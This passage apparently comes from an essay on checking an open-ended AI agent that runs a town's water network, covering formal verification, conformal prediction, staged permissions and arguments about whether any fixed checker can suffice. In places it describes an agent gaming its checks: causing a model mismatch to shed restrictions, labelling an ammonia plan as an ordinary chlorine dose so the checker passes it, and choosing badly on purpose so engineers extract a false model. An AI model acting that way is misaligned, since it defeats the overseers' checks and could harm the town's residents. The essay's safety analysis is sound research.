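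They also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that the model describes. At the highest rate of disturbance, 50 per cent, this reduced the number of starting positions that led to a crash from 41 to 34.

Freeing the agent after a mismatch is reasonable for a car with three possible actions, one of which is braking. It would be risky for the manager, because the restriction had ruled out the most dangerous plans. An agent that could achieve more without the restriction would also have a reason to cause a mismatch.

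Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by starting with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and drops a candidate when the readings contradict it. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if one candidate is accurate and there is always an action that all of them allow. In a car-following simulation where an unknown factor multiplied the acceleration, the new method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204.

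The agent can also choose actions that rule out candidates. Suppose one model of the town's pump predicts that running it backwards sends water east, and another predicts that the water still goes west. Running the pump backwards at full speed on a hot afternoon is unsafe under the second model. Running it backwards at low speed for a few minutes at night may be safe under both, and would show which model is wrong. If the agent can rule out every false candidate in this way from any state, it eventually keeps only the accurate one.

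Fulton and Platzer generate candidate models by changing a model and its proof together, for example by making a stationary obstacle mobile. Engineers still have to foresee how the model might be wrong. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes another drawback of formal methods at that time: agents could learn only in terms of states that people had defined by hand. Engineers can define such states for a tank, but doing so is much harder for a negotiation with an electricity supplier.

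### Guarantees for actions the agent chooses

Statistical methods such as *conformal prediction* use a model's past errors to set a limit on its next one, without requiring a proof about the network. Suppose the engineers have the model's pressure errors for 99 days, and the 90th smallest is 3 metres. If tomorrow is exchangeable with those days, its error will be at most 3 metres with a probability of at least 90 per cent, however bad the model is. But if the agent studies the records and then picks an unusual plan, tomorrow is no longer exchangeable with them.

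Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this *feedback covariate shift*. The past data influence which case comes next, but the same case would still produce the same distribution of results. They correct for the shift by giving each record x the weight

(probability that the agent would now choose x) / (probability of x when people collected the records).

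The agent's choice depends on the records, so the method recalculates the numerator for each record as if the agent had learned from the other records and the new case. The corrected limits provably hold at the promised rate, as long as the agent only chooses things that had some chance of appearing in the records.

A simplified example shows why such overlap matters. Suppose the town has 1,000 daily records, the operators filled the tank at midday on ten of those days, and the agent now does so every day. The other 990 records get a weight of zero. The ten midday records and the new day share the weight equally, so each gets one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the limit is the largest of the ten recorded errors. For a 95 per cent guarantee, the method sets no limit, because the new day's unknown error has a weight above 5 per cent and could be any size. The town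 would need 9,999 midday records to get a limit at the 99.99 per cent level its specification requires. With no midday records, the method can't set a limit at any level.

Fannjiang and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested the method on protein design. A model was trained on measured proteins, and a design procedure then favoured sequences with high predicted values. In one experiment, the proteins came from the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, which engineers want to package genes well. The limits held for very close to the promised 90 per cent of designs, however strongly the procedure favoured high predictions. But at the strongest setting, more than 17 per cent of designs got infinitely wide limits.

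**An infinite error limit is useful to a checker because it marks an action that the records contain no information about.** The ensemble of five pump models gave no warning about the reversed pump. Weighted conformal prediction would set no finite limit on the error for a backward speed, so a checker that used it would reject the plan. It would still miss the new valve, because the command was the same and the method would weight the old records as if nothing had changed. Fannjiang and colleagues' guarantee is also an average over cases, so it doesn't guarantee anything definite about one particular plan.

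Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can in principle handle any dependence among the data, as long as the data have a probability density. For the general method, engineers would have to know the full probability distribution and calculate the likelihood of every possible ordering of the data. Twenty data points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. They therefore also give a practical version for agents that choose each action based on all earlier results. This version again assumes that the distribution of results for a given action in given conditions does not change.

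### Using the limits to choose a policy

Engineers may also want to use these limits to decide how much freedom the agent gets. But if they pick the boldest policy that looks safe, they will tend to underestimate its risk, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that this selection invalidates the earlier guarantees, and propose a method that accounts for it.

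Their method starts from a policy that people already know to be safe, such as the operators' usual practice, and a new policy that performs better but is untested. It limits how much more often the agent may take any action than the safe policy does:

(probability under the agent's policy) / (probability under the safe policy) ≤ β.

The user sets a limit on the expected rate of violations, and the records of the safe policy determine how large β can be while the rate stays below that limit. If β is 5 and the operators fill the tank at midday on 1 per cent of days, the agent may do so on at most 5 per cent of days. The bound also limits the risk directly. If the operators' practice leads to a failure once in 100,000 days and β is 10, the agent's policy leads to one at most once in 10,000 days.

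The method makes no assumptions about what causes violations. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit sometimes even gave better results than a loose one, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't be made. But the limit is a multiple of the safe policy's probability of taking each action, so the agent can never do anything that the safe policy would never do, much like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent with its mentor. The guarantee also requires the world to respond to each action as it did before.

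That last assumption can fail when people react to the agent. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) discusses a vehicle that keeps a safe distance from pedestrians. Engineers calculate the distance from how pedestrians behaved around the old policy, but the new distance changes how the vehicle drives, and pedestrians then walk differently. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin at which this process settles, so that the margin is right for the behaviour it produces.

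The guarantees in this work differ in ways that matter for a checker. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one earlier method guarantees only that the process will eventually settle, not that it will be safe after each update. Another controls the error rate only as a long-run average. Neither guarantee rules out an early failure, so neither is enough for a town whose water main could burst in the first week.

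### Widening the limits in stages

The town can change the manager's first set of permissions later. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes a way to change a policy gradually, with a guarantee at each step. An error limit calculated under one policy is valid only for that policy. Before moving to the next policy, engineers must bound how much the change could increase the error and add that bound to the old limit. Once the new policy has run, they use its records to calculate a new limit.

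Suppose the model, under the present rules, overstates the pressure by at most 2 metres on 95 per cent of days. The engineers want to raise the pumps' top speed slightly, and calculate from the friction formula that this can add at most 0.5 metres to the error. They set the margin at 2.5 metres and allow the higher speed. If records collected at that speed support a limit of 2.1 metres, the next extension starts from 2.1 metres. If they kept adding 0.5 metres without collecting new records, the margin would reach 7 metres after ten extensions, and the checker would reject many useful plans.

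The bound for each step must come from outside the old records, which contain nothing about the new policy. The friction formula can supply a bound for a slightly faster pump, but no calculation from the old model would have supplied one for the fast-closing valve, because that model left out surges. Small steps are therefore safe only where engineers have reason to believe that a small change in the action has a small effect.

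Revalidation is also slow. With trials alone, each extension would need about 30,000 failure-free days, or 82 years, to meet the specification. The engineers would therefore have to rely on known mechanisms and conservative envelopes, and use trials to look for mistakes in them. Permissions can also interact. A pump speed that is safe with the old valves may be unsafe with new ones, and ten permissions form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. Engineers can avoid testing every combination if they know how the parts affect one another, but the manager may change those effects too.

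Staged widening gives up some of the benefit of an open-ended agent. The manager can still combine permitted commands in ways people didn't expect, but it can't use a new kind of action until people have tested it. The town may lose very little if the water network needs only better pumping. It loses more if most of the manager's value comes from finding new suppliers, equipment and methods.

Some permissions also can't be tried safely on a small scale. The engineers can run a pump backwards for a few minutes, but they can't learn the effects of a contract by signing it for a month if the supplier never cuts the power in that month. A person would have to judge such a step from what people know about contracts and suppliers, so the manager could take on such work only as fast as people could assess its proposals.

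## Is there a sound argument that no fixed purpose can suffice?

So far, every way of limiting or checking the manager has left some of its possible plans uncovered, but that doesn't prove that all other methods must fail. A proof would have to show that, whatever purpose the engineers fix in advance, an open-ended agent will eventually propose a plan for which their model is inadequate.

The claim that no fixed purpose can suffice is false if taken literally. If the purpose is only to approve no dangerous plan, a model that predicts a burst pipe for every plan is always adequate. The claim worth testing is that no fixed purpose can both keep the town safe and let the agent do new things. Work in logic, economics and AI safety suggests several arguments for this claim, although most of it isn't about certificates.

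### Conditions that nobody can list

In 1960, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would decide what to do by logical deduction from what it knew. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, later described a difficulty with this idea, the *qualification problem*. To deduce that a rowboat can cross a river, the program would need to know that the oars and rowlocks are there, that none of them is broken and that they fit each other. People could keep adding conditions until the rule was almost impossible to apply, and someone would still think of another. Applied to a checker, the problem gives this argument:

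1. A model is adequate for checking a plan only if its builders have stated every condition under which the plan's actions have their predicted effects.
2. Nobody can state all of these conditions.
3. Therefore no model is adequate for checking any plan.

The argument proves too much, because it would also rule out the scheduler's certificate and Parker's storm-surge model. Critics of formal guarantees similarly point out that the Perseverance rover's engineers used formal methods to rule out bugs in the landing software but didn't prove that the rover would land safely on Mars. Landing safely is a fixed purpose, so this criticism is about the gap between any model and the world, not open-ended agents in particular.

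The first premise is the weak one, because Parker requires only that success be very probable. During the five years when the town chose its pump schedules at random, fuses blew and filters clogged about as often as they normally do. A record without failures over those years limits the combined chance of all such mishaps, including those nobody listed. Similarly, the error rate ε in the rule for carrying a guarantee from model to world is a single number that covers everything the model leaves out.

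McCarthy rejected probabilities as a solution to his problem. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of the strange possibilities, so they never assign those possibilities a probability. This is a good objection to a program that must calculate the odds of each mishap, but engineers can measure how often a pump fails without knowing why.

A measured failure rate is much less useful against an agent that finds new ways to act. McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. An "inventive dunce" suggests crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream, because the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one, and then suggests a helicopter. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a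 sea monster might swallow it. We could use records of many earlier boat crossings to estimate how often leaks sink the boat, but not to learn anything about the bridge.

People who set puzzles assume that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions. Circumscription is McCarthy's formal version of that assumption. Suppose the known facts imply that a blown fuse, a jammed valve or a dry well can stop a pump from filling the tank, and imply nothing else that can. Circumscription then adds the conjecture

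if x prevents the tank from filling, then x is a blown fuse, a jammed valve or a dry well.

If the engineers learn that lightning can also stop the pump, the conjecture no longer follows. But in an ordinary logical proof, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so the verifier's proof about the model stays valid whatever the engineers learn later. They may still have to give up their assumption that the model includes everything relevant.

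Engineers can sometimes make such an assumption true through the system's design. If the scheduler can only output a number from one to five, it has no sixth action. For a manager with an internet connection and a budget, "there is no other way to act" would be a conjecture, and probably false. The qualification problem therefore makes certification harder as the agent gains freedom, but not impossible.

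### Outcomes for which the model has no variable

Suppose the chlorine runs out before the water reaches the edge of town. The manager discovers that adding ammonia turns the chlorine into chloramine, a disinfectant that lasts longer. In some old lead pipes, this change dissolves a mineral layer that had kept lead out of the water. The engineers' model tracks pressure, the tank level and chlorine, but not ammonia, chloramine or lead. If the manager enters its plan as a longer-lasting dose of chlorine, the model predicts that everything it tracks will stay within the limits, and the checker approves the plan.

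The specification doesn't help either. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, people express the specification in terms of the world model, so the model has to describe the world in enough detail to state it. Without a variable for lead, the engineers can't write a rule against lead. This suggests another argument:

1. A checker can judge only those outcomes that its model can describe.
2. An open-ended agent will eventually propose a plan with a harmful outcome that the model can't describe.
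3. Therefore the checker will eventually pass a harmful plan.

Economists and philosophers call the discovery of new possibilities *growing awareness*. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how a person's beliefs should change when it happens. The rule that takes its name from their work keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If A and B are old possibilities, P their probability before the discovery and P⁺ their probability after it, then

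P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the engineers thought that a treatment had a 90 per cent chance of leaving chlorine normal and a 10 per cent chance of leaving it too low. Then they learn that it might release lead instead. If they give lead a 20 per cent chance, the old figures become 72 and 8 per cent. If they give it a 1 per cent chance, the old figures become 89.1 and 9.9 per cent. The ratio is nine to one in both cases, so the rule permits either and doesn't determine the probability of lead, which the checker needs.

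An earlier version of the paper by Karni and Vierø distinguishes new acts, new consequences, and new links between acts and consequences. Dosing with ammonia is a new act for the engineers, and lead in the water is a new consequence. The fast-closing valve created a new link, because the model already included closing a valve and bursting a pipe but assigned zero probability to the first causing the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't correct that mistake, because an event with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

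Researchers also disagree about whether the old ratios should stay fixed. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that reverse Bayesianism holds only under its advocates' assumptions and that rationality doesn't require it in general. For example, the ammonia can feed bacteria that use up the disinfectant, so engineers who learn about the ammonia may have reason to raise the probability of low chlorine relative to normal chlorine. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out states that people had thought possible. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes treating the change in awareness as a separate step that people must complete before assigning new probabilities.

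So there is no agreed rule by which a checker could update itself when the agent discovers something. People would have to revise its model, but not its purpose. The purpose "Nobody falls ill from the water" covered lead before anyone thought of lead, and the engineers can add a variable for lead without changing that purpose. If the argument works, it rules out a fixed list of variables rather than a fixed purpose.

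However, its second premise may not hold for every model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss world models, the most ambitious of which would come with proofs that they are sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics. They think current theories are probably completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification could forbid moving a system outside those domains. Such a model would cover chloramine and lead even if nobody had thought of them, because the laws that govern atoms govern both.

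This is a good reply to the claim of impossibility, but it is of little use to the town. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense. The engineers would also need to know which streets have lead pipes, and somebody would have to define illness in terms of physics. Much of the biology is missing too. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* puts the share of RNA that is still unknown at about 40 per cent. It also mentions a kind of RNA that assembles itself into rectangles in the gut and has no known function. This kind was discovered only recently, so earlier models of the gut could not have had a variable for it.

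The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a checker can reject a plan without describing what might go wrong. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine and have beliefs about how likely such discoveries are. Similarly, if three of the last 100 new water treatments had effects that nobody had foreseen, the engineers could give each new treatment a 3 per cent chance of an unforeseen effect. Since the specification allows only one failure in 10,000, the checker would reject the ammonia even without a variable for lead. But it would have to recognise the treatment as new, which it can't do if the manager describes the plan as an ordinary dose of chlorine.

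### An agent that knows more than the engineers

A different argument starts from the agent's knowledge:

1. Engineers can validate a model for a question only if they can tell whether its answers are right.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will propose plans that raise questions whose answers they can't check.
3. Therefore their model will eventually lack validation for the agent's plans.

The second premise is plausible. Richens and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that agents' capabilities will outpace people's ability to model complex environments accurately. They point out that AI systems already solve prediction problems in fields that nobody can yet model.

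But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Engineers who would never have thought of adding ammonia could run treated water through a length of old pipe on a bench and measure the lead. The gap in knowledge matters most when no small trial is safe or informative, as with the electricity contract, or when the engineers don't know there is anything to test. Engineers could also use other AI systems to help build the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs that people can read, but expect accuracy to be a main challenge.

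They also give two answers to critics who think the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which makes the guarantee weaker where the model is less reliable. Second, the objection applies to every way of making AI safe, because any method relies on beliefs about the world that might be false. A world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

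This is a fair answer to someone who objects to world models but trusts another method that needs the same knowledge. But it gives the town no reason to think its model is good enough, since all the methods might fail. Some methods need less knowledge than others. A mechanical limit on a pump's speed works whether or not anyone understands the chemistry of the pipes, although it protects only against harms that require a fast pump.

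Their remaining answer is that an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans only in a world that someone can model well enough. The theorem by Richens and colleagues about competent agents supports a version of this. They add that where nobody can feasibly learn such a model, an agent has no guarantee of success at long tasks and has to learn as it goes, no faster than it can interact with the world.

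**But the agent would have that model, and the town needs the checker to have one.** The reply also doesn't cover accidents. A manager would need to understand the lead pipes to poison the town deliberately without being caught, but it could poison people without knowing that lead was involved if it only wanted longer-lasting chlorine. Dalrymple and colleagues give this reply with loss-of-control scenarios in mind, where it is much more convincing.

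### Taking the model from the agent

Extracting the agent's model from its choices between goals, as Richens and colleagues suggest, could close the gap. If this worked for the town's manager, the checker would improve as the manager did.

The proof assumes that probabilities are fixed and the state is fully visible, although Cifuentes has partly relaxed the second assumption. Ten gauges with ten possible readings each give ten billion states, compared with 20 in the test by Richens and colleagues. They leave scalable methods for future work.

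The engineers must also describe each goal using states they can name. They can't offer the manager a choice that involves lead until they have thought of lead, so the procedure can correct the probabilities in their model but can't supply a missing variable. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks can sometimes find features without naming them beforehand, but someone would still have to work out that a feature stood for lead.

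The procedure also depends on the agent pursuing the goals it receives. If the manager deliberately chose badly in certain tests, the engineers would extract a false model. If it pursued every goal sincerely but had mistaken beliefs, they would extract those mistakes too. Richens and colleagues show that for an agent that is competent by the standards of its own world model, the procedure recovers that model instead of the true probabilities. A checker built from it would share the manager's mistaken beliefs, so it could catch deliberate harm but not an honest error.

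Even a perfectly accurate extracted model might not predict the effects of a new action. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change within the same time step. The probabilities an agent needs for its goals almost never show which of the two affects the other. In the water network, pressure and leakage might both rise within five minutes of a pump starting. An agent that controls only the pump doesn't need to know whether the pressure causes the leakage, but it does once it buys a device that changes the pressure directly.

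### Two proofs of impossibility

The manager also writes control code, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies a limit on what anyone can check about programs. Suppose a checker could read any control program and correctly answer whether it will ever open the relief valve. The manager could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the valve if the answer is "never", and otherwise keeps it shut. Either answer about this program would be wrong, so no such checker can exist, even with a perfect model of the pipes.

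This rules out one fixed purpose, giving a correct verdict on every possible program. It doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "not proved". The manager's program would get that answer, and the manager would have to write one whose behaviour is easier to prove. Defenders of formal guarantees similarly say they don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design software to be verifiable.

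A similar argument applies to the world outside the computer. Suppose two towns have identical records and neither has ever used ammonia. In the first, ammonia would release lead from the pipes, while in the second it would be harmless. A checker that has only these records and the same background assumptions must treat a plan to use ammonia alike in both towns. Passing the plan would be a disastrous mistake in the first town, but rejecting it would block a useful treatment in the second. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if the checker passes the plan with probability p, its chance of error is p in the first town and 1 − p in the second, and at least one of these is a half or more.

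This argument is sound for any action whose effects can't be determined from the existing evidence and assumptions. With only that evidence and those assumptions, no checker can pass every safe new plan and reject every dangerous one. But the checker is limited here by its evidence, not its purpose. If the engineers ran a bench test with a piece of old pipe, they would learn which town they live in, and the checker could then give the right verdict under the same purpose.

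### Retreating to an easier purpose

Both proofs allow a checker that sometimes gives no answer. Parker's exchange with Katzav suggests how a purpose could allow for such non-answers. Katzav doubted that anyone could show climate models to be adequate for prediction, and Parker replied in *Model Evaluation* that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose.

The town could adopt that purpose and use its model to show what might go wrong. A warning that ammonia could release lead would be a good reason to stop the plan, even if nobody knew how likely that was. But the lack of a warning is evidence of safety only if the model would have revealed nearly every real danger. A model that is adequate for showing possible harms can therefore justify rejecting a plan without being adequate for approving one.

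A more useful purpose would be to approve a plan only when the model has an answer that the engineers have reason to trust, and otherwise to pass the plan to a person. This purpose can stay the same however inventive the agent becomes, because the checker can pass on a surprising plan without having to analyze it. If the engineers list the permitted chemicals, for instance, the checker only has to detect that ammonia isn't on the list.

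Defenders of formal guarantees have proposed the same approach for machines that make DNA. Critics had objected that proving such a machine harmless would require a model of the human body far beyond current science. The defenders replied that a safety board could list the permitted sequences, and engineers would then only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, but the checker would not have to model any biology.

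Lists of this kind work for an agent's direct actions, but much less well for their consequences. One critic illustrates the difference with an example from software. A programmer might prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the programmer would need to know about every database the program might reach to prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

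Recognising unfamiliar plans also requires information that the checker may not have. A checker that receives only the command to close a valve can't tell the old valve from the fast-closing one, so it must either refuse every such command or risk approving one that bursts a pipe. The engineers can avoid this choice by requiring the manager to seek approval for new equipment as well as for commands. The checker would still miss changes that the manager doesn't know it is causing, such as the loss of the mineral layer inside the pipes, unless someone thinks to measure them.
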